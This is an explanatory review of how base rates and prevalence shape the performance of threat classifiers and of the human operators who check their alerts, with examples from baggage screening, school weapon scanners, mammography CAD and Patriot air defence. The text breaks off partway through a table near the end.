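More data can make alerts less informative if the rule for raising them stays the same. Pollanen (2025), *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes a hypothetical system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator. In a city of a million innocent people, the system flags about 226 of them. With 2,000 such indicators and the same rule, it would flag about 83,000. If the city also had ten real targets and the system flagged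 all of them, doubling the indicators would reduce its PPV from 4% to about 0.01%.

### Why a detector that tests well can disappoint

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) addresses this problem for managers who buy detectors for the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Developers judge a detector by its hit rate and false alarm rate, but operators experience the share of alarms that are real (the PPV) and the share of cleared items that are harmless. In Cazares's example, a cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It detects 90% of the explosives and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other items. Those rates look good in a test report, but only 90 of the scanner's 590 alarms are real, and operators who keep finding nothing may start to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

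A test can hide this problem if threats are more common in it than in the field. If developers tested the baggage classifier on equal numbers of threats and harmless bags, 95% of its alerts would be real, compared with 16% at the checkpoint. Cazares still recommends testing at 50% prevalence because a test with 100 threats then needs only 200 items, instead of 10,000 at 1% prevalence. Analysts can then calculate the PPV for the field from the measured hit and false alarm rates and an estimate of the real prevalence.

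This works for a machine with a fixed threshold, as long as the test items resemble those in the field, but not for its operator, whose hit and false alarm rates change with prevalence. In Evans and colleagues' study, for example, breast radiologists missed more of the same cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. Testing a classifier and its operator together at 50% prevalence would probably overstate how many rare threats they would detect in service.

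To raise a low PPV, Cazares proposes having a second, more expensive detector check the first one's alarms. In the cargo example, the second detector receives 590 items, 90 of them with explosives. It detects 88 of these and raises 20 false alarms, so 81% of the final alarms are real. Cazares points out that the improvement may come simply from the higher prevalence among the items the second detector checks, and in this example nearly all of it does. If the second detector had checked all 10,100 items with the same hit and false alarm rates, it would have raised about 98 real alarms and 400 false ones, for a PPV of 20%.

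However, the second detector adds its own misses. The first detector misses 10 of the 100 explosives and the second misses another 2. A person who reviews alerts acts as the second detector and can miss far more. In the baggage example, the reviewer who weighs both errors equally would let through 41 of the 95 threats that the classifier correctly flagged. With the 5 that the classifier missed, 46 of the 100 threats would get through.

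### Weapon detectors in schools

Guns in schools are so rare that even several rounds of filtering can leave a reviewer with very few real threats. In Baltimore County, Maryland, the company Omnilert uses software to search school security footage for objects that resemble guns, and its staff check the alerts before forwarding them to the school district. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the state's Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. The Inspector General also found that fewer than 1% of the alerts Omnilert forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. The Baltimore Banner puts the number of forwarded alerts in the thousands.

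So of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than 4 led to such a call. If the need for police is a fair measure of a real threat, the prevalence for school staff in Baltimore County was under 1% after two rounds of screening, whereas a single round raised it to 15% in Cazares's example.

A lawsuit against Omnilert and the county alleges that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. That figure is only a rough measure because, as Matthews notes, some of the alerts involved replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a realistic toy gun could count as a false alarm or a useful warning, depending on the definition.

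The lawsuit concerns an alert in October 2025 about a student who had been eating crisps. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. Three safety officials reviewed the alert and cancelled it within about two minutes, according to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). The principal overlooked the cancellation and reported the alert. The students say police then held them at gunpoint.

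A stated probability of 90% can be accurate for one mix of images and very wrong for another. Suppose the 90% is correct for a collection in which half of the images show guns, which implies a likelihood ratio of 9. If only one in 10,000 suspicious objects at a school is a gun, the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of 0.09%.

Performance is easier to measure for walk-through scanners than for cameras, because each person who enters counts as one item. Cazares explains that a system monitoring a continuous scene has no natural count of the times it correctly raised no alarm. Its false alarms can be counted per hour or per camera, but not as a share of harmless items.

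CBS News reports that scanners at schools in Upper Darby, near Philadelphia, produced 70,000 alerts from nearly 800,000 entries, a rate of about 9%. Most alerts were for umbrellas, laptops and glasses cases, and the schools found no guns on anyone in that period. If staff would have noticed any gun behind an alert, the 95% upper bound on the true share of alerts caused by guns is about 1 in 23,000.

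Manufacturers' figures are less useful for judging what share of alerts are real. Evolv, which makes scanners of this kind, reports a "clear rate" of 90.7% for morning arrivals at a high school in South Carolina. With the roughly 3,100 students a day that Evolv reports there, about 290 are stopped each morning. The company's bag scanner alerted far less often, on 1.5% of more than 336,000 bags between October 2025 and March 2026, or about 5,000 bags. If one bag in 10,000 had contained a weapon and the scanner had detected every one, 34 of those alerts, or 0.7%, would have been real.

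A clear rate also doesn't show how many weapons passed through. Prince William County, Virginia, reported that 93% of students walked through its scanners without a search, according to WTOP's *In first year of weapon scanners, no guns brought to Prince William* (2024). The county found no guns that year, but this doesn't prove the headline's claim that none were brought, because people whom a scanner clears normally go to class without further checks. In another lawsuit, a student injured in a fatal shooting in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that Omnilert's software failed to detect the gunman's pistol before the shooting. No court has yet established this.

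Schools face the same tradeoff as in the threshold table. According to Education Week (2026), they can reduce false alarms by making the detectors less sensitive, but then risk missing guns and knives. Some districts make false alerts easier to recognise without changing the threshold by having students hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through, so staff can see at once what set off the sensor. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that one school stopped using its detector because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

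### When the classifier passes on only the uncertain cases

In some systems, the classifier instead decides the cases it can label as threats or non-threats with high confidence and passes the rest to a person, an approach computer scientists call learning to defer. The person then sees only the uncertain cases, and the share of threats among them depends on which kinds of cases the classifier labels with low confidence.

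*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of deferral and found that all of them passed on a disproportionate share of the rare class. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of the images, they deferred 38–48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, 12–16% of the images the doctor sees would show a collapsed lung.

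The imbalance was greater when the team removed most examples of one class from only the training data. For galaxy images, about 90% of those deferred by two of the three methods then came from the class that was rare in training, compared with just over half when the training data were balanced. If a classifier is trained on few examples of a class and then used where that class is common, the set it sends to its operator can therefore consist almost entirely of that class.

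Pesenti and colleagues next tested how such sets affect people. They asked 226 people recruited online to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, and told them that an AI model had deferred these images. Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the set, depending on the group. Participants saw six examples of each class beforehand but weren't told the proportions or whether their answers were right. In the table, the first two figures for non-smooth galaxies are calculated from each group's overall accuracy.

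| Smooth galaxies in the set | Smooth galaxies classified correctly | Non-smooth galaxies classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 65% |
| 50% | 72% | 78% |
| 90% | 62% | 86% |

People did worse on whichever class was common, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. If smooth galaxies are the targets, the rates imply that d' stayed between about 1.2 and 1.4 while the criterion rose from −0.22 to 0.39 as smooth galaxies became more common. In the two unbalanced groups, people got about 65% of answers right, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 90%.

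Pesenti and colleagues suggest this is a "test-taker's effect". Students who have answered "B" several times in a row on a multiple-choice test may doubt themselves and choose something else, because they expect the correct answers to be spread evenly. In the two unbalanced groups, the longer people had repeated one answer, the more often they were wrong when they switched. The balanced group did not show this pattern. The team calls this analysis exploratory.

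This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would also appear in people who paid no attention to runs. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, long runs are mostly runs of "smooth", so a switch after a long run is usually to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong. Given the accuracy rates in the table, if each answer were independent of earlier ones, switches would be right 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after a run of five.

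The overall share of each answer is better evidence for the idea that people expected a balance. The accuracy rates imply that people answered "smooth" about 40%, 47% and 57% of the time when the true shares were 10%, 50% and 90%. If the other two groups had been as accurate on each class as the balanced group, they would have answered "smooth" 27% and 67% of the time. So people seem to have shifted their answers towards an even split.

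Lyu and colleagues' account of prevalence-induced concept change, in which people without feedback monitor how often they give each answer, predicts the same result. As in the coloured-dot task that first revealed the effect, people in the galaxy task judged one object at a time, the boundary between the categories was vague, and they received no feedback and weren't told the odds. Comparison with recent images could also explain the result, since a slightly blurred spiral may look more structured after a long series of smooth galaxies. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. In searches for clearly defined targets, people without feedback usually still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the galaxy result may not carry over to an operator looking for a pistol in an X-ray image.

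Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. The blood-cell experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed suggest that this might reduce mistakes on the common class but increase them on the rare one, since students who knew the proportions missed about half of the cancerous cells when these were rare. That would be an improvement overall for galaxies, but harmful if the rare items were threats.

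## How do operators use alerts, and do they catch the classifier's errors?

An operator who works with a classifier has two sources of evidence, the image and the classifier's output. The output changes the odds of a threat before the operator looks at the image. The baggage classifier flags 95% of threats and 5% of harmless bags, so at 1% prevalence the odds of a threat are 19 to 99 after an alert and 1 to 1,881 without one. An ideal operator treats these odds as the new prevalence and uses a different criterion in each case.

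The ideal criterion is still ln(β)/d', as *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* explains, but β now depends on the odds of a threat given the classifier's output. An alert adds ln(19), or 2.94, to the log odds of a threat, and no alert subtracts the same amount. An operator with a d' of 2 should lower the criterion by 1.47 after an alert and raise it by 1.47 when there is none. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal criterion is 2.30 without a classifier, 0.83 after an alert and 3.77 when there is no alert. Even after an alert, this operator should lean towards "no threat", because five out of six alerts are false.

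If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that exactly offsets the rarity of threats, and the ideal criterion is 0 without a classifier, −1.47 after an alert and 1.47 when there is no alert. The table shows the results for 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a threat, with a loss of 1 for each false alarm and 99 for each miss.

| Who decides | Threats missed | Harmless bags flagged | Total loss |
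|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 15.9 | 1,571 | 3,141 |
| Classifier alone | 5.0 | 495 | 990 |
| Ideal operator with the classifier | 4.0 | 401 | 801 |

The operator is much worse than the classifier at telling threats from harmless bags, but still improves on the classifier's decisions. Among bags that trigger an alert, the ideal operator clears about 158 of the 495 harmless ones and wrongly clears fewer than one of the 95 threats. Among bags that don't trigger an alert, the operator finds, on average, 1.6 of the 5 threats that the classifier missed, and flags 63 harmless bags.

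This ideal operator misses 68% of the threats that the classifier missed, but would miss only 16% of all threats when working alone. Even an operator who uses a good classifier well will therefore have a higher miss rate when it gives no alert, so the higher rate does not by itself show that the operator trusts the classifier too much.

### When the operator and the classifier make the same mistakes

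These calculations assume that the operator's errors and the classifier's errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to misjudge a harmless bag that the classifier misclassified than any other harmless bag. This assumption is doubtful when both use the same X-ray image.

Suppose that the classifier reports a numerical score and that, among bags of the same kind, its scores have a correlation of ρ with the operator's own impressions. If d₁ and d₂ are their separate sensitivities, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of

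d' = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

The classifier in the example has a d' of 3.29. If an operator with a d' of 2 also views the same image, the best combination of the two reaches 3.85 when the correlation ρ is 0, but only 3.32 when ρ is 0.5, which is almost no improvement over the classifier alone.

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analysed a human and an alarm as two partly correlated detectors. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm alone the best balance of hits and false alarms. The paper showed that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and the human together, and that designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account. When there are many weak alerts, a busy operator may have to skip some that an operator with plenty of time could sort through.

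### Do people shift their criterion far enough?

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with ideal performance. In three experiments of about 40 people each, participants judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue dots. On some blocks of trials, an automated aid gave its answer first. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they got feedback after every answer.

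The aid raised participants' d' from about 2 to about 2.6. But the aid's own d' was 3, so participants would have done better by repeating its answers. They shifted their criterion in the right direction after each of the aid's answers, but only about half as far as an ideal observer would have.

In the baggage example, an operator who shifted only half as far as the ideal would miss 5.9 threats and flag 584 harmless bags, for a total loss of about 1,170. That is worse than the loss of 990 from acting on every alert and ignoring every cleared bag. Most of the extra false alarms come from cleared bags, where the operator flags 388 harmless ones to find 3 of the 5 remaining threats. An operator who gives the classifier too little weight therefore catches more of its misses but raises many more false alarms.

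More information from the aid did not help in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments. Participants' d' rose by 0.48 when the aid gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, and by 0.55 in another experiment where it gave only a colour. Rewarding accuracy with points did not bring people close to the ideal either. But Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, found that aids that could express uncertainty tended to help people slightly more than a yes-or-no aid did, though the difference could be chance.

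Similar shortfalls occur in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the inefficient use of an aid in simulated security screening. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which people compared faces with help from a facial recognition system. People who had the system's advice consistently did worse than the system alone.

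*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people did a task with the help of an aid. Their performance fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when following the aid would have helped most. Better classifiers may therefore improve the joint performance of operator and classifier by less than their own accuracy suggests.

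It is less clear what people are doing when they fall short. They may shift their criterion after each of the aid's verdicts but by too little, which *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls "sluggish". This would resemble how people respond to prevalence in tasks without an aid. But Bartlett and McCarley point out that any tendency to agree with an aid makes the criterion look different after "yes" and "no" verdicts. Someone who copied the aid on some trials and ignored it on the rest would produce this difference without shifting their criterion.

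Bartlett and McCarley tested a version of that strategy in which people defer to the aid on 93% of trials because it is right 93% of the time. It predicted participants' overall d' well, but it also predicted that their answers would differ much more between the aid's two verdicts than they did, so participants probably did not decide this way.

### Ignoring alarms that are usually false

When most alerts are false, operators may respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had people respond to warnings while doing a tracking task, and varied how often the warnings were true. People responded quickly when most warnings were true and usually slowly when few were. In between, responses split into a fast group and a slow group.

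Getty and colleagues concluded that people's strategies were close to optimal for the bonuses and penalties in the experiment, so slow responses are not necessarily careless. Responding to every false warning also interrupts important work. An employer that wants fast responses to warnings that are usually false has to penalize slow responses to real ones heavily enough, or make interrupting other work less disruptive.

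People do not always respond so sensibly. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and sounded alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, while about 10% responded to all of them or none.

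Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy when people can't check whether an alarm is true. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Unless something distinguishes one alarm from another, the best strategy is to respond to all of them or none.

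Matching would do far more damage behind the baggage classifier, where 16% of alerts are real. An operator who responded to a random 16% of them would ignore about 80 of the 95 threats. Without other evidence, the operator would do better to search every flagged bag if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a needless search. The students' lowest rate was 25%, so applying their behaviour to 16% is a modest extrapolation. But screeners can also look at the image, which should help them choose which alerts to pursue.

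Access to other evidence may explain why air traffic controllers did not show a cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 real-world alerts that two aircraft might come too close, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and they often acted before the alert came. They could see the aircraft on radar and did not depend on the alert to notice a conflict.

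That is reassuring evidence from experienced professionals at work, but more than half of their alerts were true, so we can infer little from it about school staff who receive thousands of alerts and almost never see a gun. Differences between facilities in workload or staffing, rather than in false alert rates, may also explain some of the differences in how they responded.

### How reliable does an aid have to be?

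A 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon is often cited for a threshold of about 70% reliability. According to Swanson's summary, people do worse with an aid below that threshold than without one, and Swanson infers that they lose all trust in it. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75% and warn that people may instead continue to depend on a worse aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

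*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* found that participants partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding to uninformative ones throughout the experiment. Uninformative warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants needed for their judgement.

Neither the 70% nor the 75% reliability threshold is a safe guide for rare threats, because reliability here means the share of all verdicts that are right, which depends heavily on prevalence. At 1% prevalence, a classifier that never alerts is 99% reliable. The classifier in the baggage example is 95% reliable, yet 84% of its alerts are false.

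### Do false alarms also make people distrust silence?

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the classifier alerts, from reliance, which is not acting when it gives no alert. Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often alerts are correct, and reliance only on how often the classifier is correct when it gives no alert. An operator who had seen many false alarms would then be slower to act on alerts but no more likely to check items the classifier had cleared.

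*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred on half of the trials. One group had no aid for detecting failures, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid detected every failure but also gave false alarms on 80% of trials without a failure. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 80% of failures.

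Misses affected only reliance. When the miss-prone aid did sound, students responded in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect aid. False alarms seemed to affect both reliance and the response to alarms. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.7 seconds to respond to true alarms. They also steered worse before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge even though this aid never missed a failure. They detected failures less accurately than students with no aid (a d' of 2.0 compared with 3.0).

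Students may also have watched the gauge to prepare for an alarm, since the aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials and they could expect one within seconds. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the students' responses were slow, but the experiment cannot fully separate preparing for an alarm from distrusting the aid's silence.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler removed this problem by showing a verdict on every trial. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained one. A red or green cue appeared two seconds before each image, and students got feedback after each answer. They measured compliance and reliance by how far the students' criterion moved from where it was on trials without cues.

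Compliance did not change reliably when the green cue became less accurate. Students whose red cue was right 95% of the time relied on the green cue, but those whose red cue was right only 75% of the time showed no reliance on it, although their green cue was right 90% of the time. An ideal observer with their unaided d' would have raised the criterion by more than 1.5 after a green cue. Each group had only 15 people, so the lack of an effect on compliance is weak evidence, but the loss of reliance is harder to dismiss.

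Wickens and Colcombe's results suggest the opposite. Student pilots steered a simulated aircraft while an alert warned them of possible collisions. When the alert became more prone to false alarms, pilots complied with it less but steered better. This suggests that they relied more on the absence of an alert as a sign of safety, which was appropriate because the alert also missed fewer conflicts after the change.

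The error counts help explain the difference. For every 80 aircraft, the aid made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. The share of alerts that were right fell only from 78% to 72%, while the share of silences that were right rose from 71% to 82%. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, only 56% of the alarms were true. False alarms may reduce reliance only slightly when they replace misses, but more when they add to the errors people see.

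No single cut-off for alert accuracy fits all three experiments, because the pilots relied on an aid whose alerts were right 72% of the time, while the students in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment did not rely on one whose alerts were right 75% of the time. The experiments also measured reliance differently. When threats are rare, false alerts could do harm if they lead baggage screeners to check cleared bags too. Screeners would then spend time on cleared bags, of which one in 1,900 contains a threat, and have less time for flagged bags, of which one in six does.

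### Monitoring automation that seldom fails

Checking cleared bags makes sense when the classifier misses many threats. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students knew that the miss-prone aid missed four failures out of five, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. But when an aid is good, its mistakes are themselves rare targets, so the operator has little reason to expect one at any given moment.

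Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, asked people to steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored for engine malfunctions. People had to step in when the system failed to respond to a malfunction. The system's reliability stayed either high or low for some people and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. People caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant.

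Rarity does not fully explain the poor monitoring, because people also monitored poorly when the system was fairly unreliable, as long as its reliability stayed constant. They may have settled into a fixed way of dividing their attention and stopped checking whether it still worked. In a second experiment, participants monitored the system very well when they had no other task, so competing work seems to have been important. A screener who only audits cleared bags may be less prone to this problem, but will still see very few threats.

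Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to testing a highly reliable system in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, where the automation failed only once in a session. When people had other tasks, only about half of them noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. This resembles the decline in detections among radar operators during a long watch. However, d' and c cannot be calculated from one failure per person, so the result does not show whether people needed more evidence or were not looking.

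People can become more likely to check an aid's output after seeing it make errors. Swanson describes a 2008 experiment in which people whose aid had always been right relied on it without looking at other available information, while those whose aid had made errors were less complacent. An employer could provide that experience by planting failures. To test whether operators catch the classifier's misses, the employer would have to plant threats that the classifier clears. Planted threats that always trigger an alert would give operators more practice at confirming alerts and might make them trust the classifier even more when it gives no alert.

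### When a computer marks the wrong spot

Radiologists have long used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks areas of a mammogram that might show cancer and leaves the radiologist to decide what they are. Unlike an alert about a whole bag, a mark shows the radiologist where to look, so it can affect how much of the rest of the image they search.

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, imitated such a system with letters on a background that resembled breast tissue. The analysis covered 163 people, who looked for a T among Ls in displays of which a third contained a T. One group saw no marks. Two other groups saw a red circle around one letter in every display with a T and in half of the displays without one. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time for one of these groups and 25% of the time for the other.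 People knew that the circle could be wrong, but not how often.

| Marks | All targets found | Found when marked | Found when the mark was elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | – | – |
| On 25% of targets | 67% | 84% | 62% |
| On 75% of targets | 78% | 89% | 42% |

The more accurate marks helped overall, but people who had them found only 42% of the targets when the mark was in the wrong place. When a display had a mark but no target, they searched for about 3.3 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds in the group without marks. People with the less accurate marks also used them, but searched the rest of the display about as well as people without marks.

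Part of the drop to 42% is a reasonable response to the odds. In the group with better marks, only 20% of displays with a circled L contained a T elsewhere, compared with 43% in the other group. People seemed to notice the difference, since they estimated 23% and 37% on average. For the group with no marks, the prevalence was 33%. If a fall from 33% to 20% raised the criterion by the ideal amount, people would find about half of the targets instead of 63%. The observed 42% is lower still, so they may also have stopped searching too early.

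The experiment used a target prevalence far above that of breast screening. Moher and colleagues cite earlier work by Russell and Kunar in which most displays came from a condition with 2% prevalence. Russell and Kunar found that misleading marks had similar effects at low and high prevalence, but that searches took longer when a mark was in the wrong place than when there was no mark. At 2% prevalence, a mark on a harmless item is nearly always on a display without a target, so people had even less reason to search elsewhere.

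Melina Kunar and colleagues have argued in several studies that over-reliance on incorrect marks may be a central reason CAD improved screening less than its developers hoped. Kunar and Watson found that telling people to ignore the marks reduced both misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong, but did not fully remove the marks' influence. According to Moher and colleagues, misleading marks do more harm when present from the start than when they appear after the reader's initial decision.

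Order may matter less when people judge a single object. Bartlett and McCarley cite an experiment in which people depended on an aid about equally whether its answer came before or after the image. This may be because an early mark can stop people from searching the rest of a mammogram, but with a single object there is nothing else to search.

An aid can also mislead people by leaving a target unmarked. Bartlett and McCarley cite a 2004 study of mammogram readers by Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues as a case in which people did worse with an aid than without one. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues describe operators' "apparent over-reliance" on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes. "Apparent" is the right word because even a reader who makes good use of CAD will miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked,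 just as the ideal operator misses 68% of the threats that the baggage classifier missed. Whether readers rely on CAD too much depends on all their errors, including those on the cancers it marks correctly.

### Why AI helped in a large screening trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

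The AI did more than loosen the radiologists' criterion, because detections rose without an increase in false alarms. The radiologists were also screening real patients at the true prevalence, so the gain is hard to attribute to artificial conditions. The result is much stronger evidence about whether AI can improve screening than an experiment with letters is.

The trial is still consistent with the experiments on misleading marks. Those experiments deliberately made the aid wrong and examined those cases, whereas the trial counted every case, and a good aid is right about most of them. In Moher and colleagues' experiment, people found 89% of marked targets and 42% of unmarked ones, compared with 63% when no marks were shown. At those rates, an aid improves detection overall if it marks more than about 45% of the targets, even though it makes people worse at finding the rest.

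The trial also used AI differently from older CAD. The software marked suspicious areas, but it also gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Two radiologists read the cases with the highest scores, where cancer was most common. The low-prevalence effect should be weaker for these readers, since they saw many more cancers per thousand images and knew the software had rated the cases high-risk. The trial did not separate this possible effect from the effects of the software's quality or its marks.

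A single radiologist was the only check on the AI's judgement for mammograms with lower scores, and cancers were rarer among these mammograms than in screening as a whole. The overall detection rate does not show how many of the cancers in this group the radiologists found, or whether they would have found more without seeing the AI's score. To find out, radiologists would have to read the same low-scoring mammograms with and without the AI's output, and the set would have to include enough cancers to compare the miss rates.

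## What does this predict for operators who supervise military threat classifiers?

The Patriot, a US Army air and missile defence system, has a computer that identifies the aircraft and missiles on its radar. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes how two soldiers monitor the computer and step in to start, change or stop what it does, which engineers call supervisory control.

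After Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the commander of Fort Bliss, a centre of Army air defence training, asked researchers to look into operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe a Catch-22 in supervising automated systems. Armies automate a task because they think a machine does it better than people, then rely on people to override the machine's errors, which works only if the operators can recognise those errors.

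How often operators judge a track (the radar record of one aircraft or missile) correctly depends on their sensitivity and their criterion, and the criterion depends on how common hostile tracks have been. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the share of hostile tracks in an air defence task and measures how the crews' hits and false alarms change. Predictions for these crews therefore rest on experiments with other people and other targets, and on a few military studies that each cover part of the question.

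### From mostly hostile training to mostly friendly skies

Crews that train or take tests with mostly hostile tracks are likely to flag too many friendly aircraft when hostile ones are rare. Suppose an operator has a d' of 2, treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and has practised until their criterion is ideal for a mix in which 80% of tracks are hostile. The ideal criterion is ln(β)/d', where β here is the odds against a track being hostile. Those odds are 0.25 during training, so the operator's criterion is −0.69. If the operator then moves to an area where 2% of tracks are hostile, the odds rise to 49 and the ideal criterion rises to 1.95.

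| How far the operator readjusts | c | Hostile tracks flagged (of 20) | Other tracks flagged (of 980) | Share of flagged tracks that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −0.69 | 19 | 372 | 5% |
| Halfway | 0.63 | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Three quarters | 1.29 | 8 | 11 | 41% |
| All the way | 1.95 | 3 | 2 | 68% |

The first half of the readjustment removes 321 of the 372 false alarms and loses about six hostile tracks. Full readjustment produces the fewest errors but misses 17 of the 20 hostile tracks, so a commander who cares more about misses would want the operator to stop partway.

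The problem is just as large when a classifier examines the tracks first. Suppose it is as accurate as the baggage classifier (95% hits, 5% false alarms) and the operator reviews only its alerts. In training, 76 of every 77 alerts are real, so the best policy is to confirm nearly all of them. In the new area, 1,000 tracks produce 68 alerts, 19 for hostile tracks and 49 false. An operator who keeps the criterion from training confirms all 19 hostile tracks and 43 of the others, so the review removes six false alerts. An operator who had fully readjusted would confirm 13 of the hostile tracks and 3 of the others. These figures assume that the operator and classifier make independent mistakes, so an operator who sees the same radar data would probably do worse.

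The prediction assumes that people adopt a liberal criterion when most items are targets and that they keep it afterwards. The evidence for the first assumption is much better. Students who judged blood cells at 90% prevalence did adopt a liberal criterion, but the carry-over experiments used training mixes of 50% targets or fewer and lasted days at most. If air defence crews adjust within a few dozen trials, as observers did in simulated baggage searches, most of the danger would come at the start of a deployment, though even one mistaken engagement could kill an aircrew.

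To test the prediction, an army could randomly assign crews to train with 80% or 20% hostile tracks, then show both groups the same mostly friendly mix. If both groups had the same criterion from the start of that mix, the prediction would be wrong. The group with 80% hostile tracks would need to train on four times as many tracks to see as many friendly aircraft as the other group. Otherwise the groups' false alarms might differ only because one had learned less about what friendly aircraft look like.

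### Long service among friendly and civilian traffic

Operators who have spent months watching airliners and friendly aircraft should miss more hostile tracks when they appear. In an attack where 800 of 1,000 tracks were hostile, an operator whose criterion was ideal for 2% hostile tracks would miss 662 of the 800. The same operator would miss 36 with the ideal criterion for the attack. Operators would change their criterion during an attack on that scale, since the first explosions would reveal that hostile tracks had become more common. A single hostile aircraft among airliners is a more realistic danger, because nothing warns the operator before it arrives.

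The prediction that operators will miss more threats when threats are rare has the most support from other fields, including the study of breast radiologists at work. But the effect could also reverse on a quiet patrol, as it might for a guard who judges strangers, because operators get little feedback and "behaving suspiciously" has no sharp boundary. Months of harmless traffic may therefore make an operator slower to recognise a known type of missile but quicker to see hostile intent in an airliner that strays off course.

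We cannot tell from past accidents which shift is stronger. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Fox, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) attribute the shootdown to poor integration of the crew and their system in *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*, but we cannot separate that cause from the crew's expectations with a single case.

An army could test this prediction by inserting a few simulated hostile and ambiguous tracks into operators' normal work, both early and late in a deployment. If the miss rate for clearly hostile tracks did not rise, the prediction would be wrong. A rise in false alarms on the ambiguous tracks would suggest the opposite effect. The inserted tracks would have to be rare, because planted targets can reduce misses.

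### A better classifier leaves errors that are harder to catch

As a classifier improves, operators should catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes, partly because they should trust it more. For example, if 2% of tracks are hostile, as before, and a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, an operator with a d' of 2 has a neutral ideal criterion without a classifier.

| Classifier | Its false alerts that the ideal operator confirms | Hostile tracks missed (of 20) | Other tracks flagged (of 980) |
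|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.2 | 155 |
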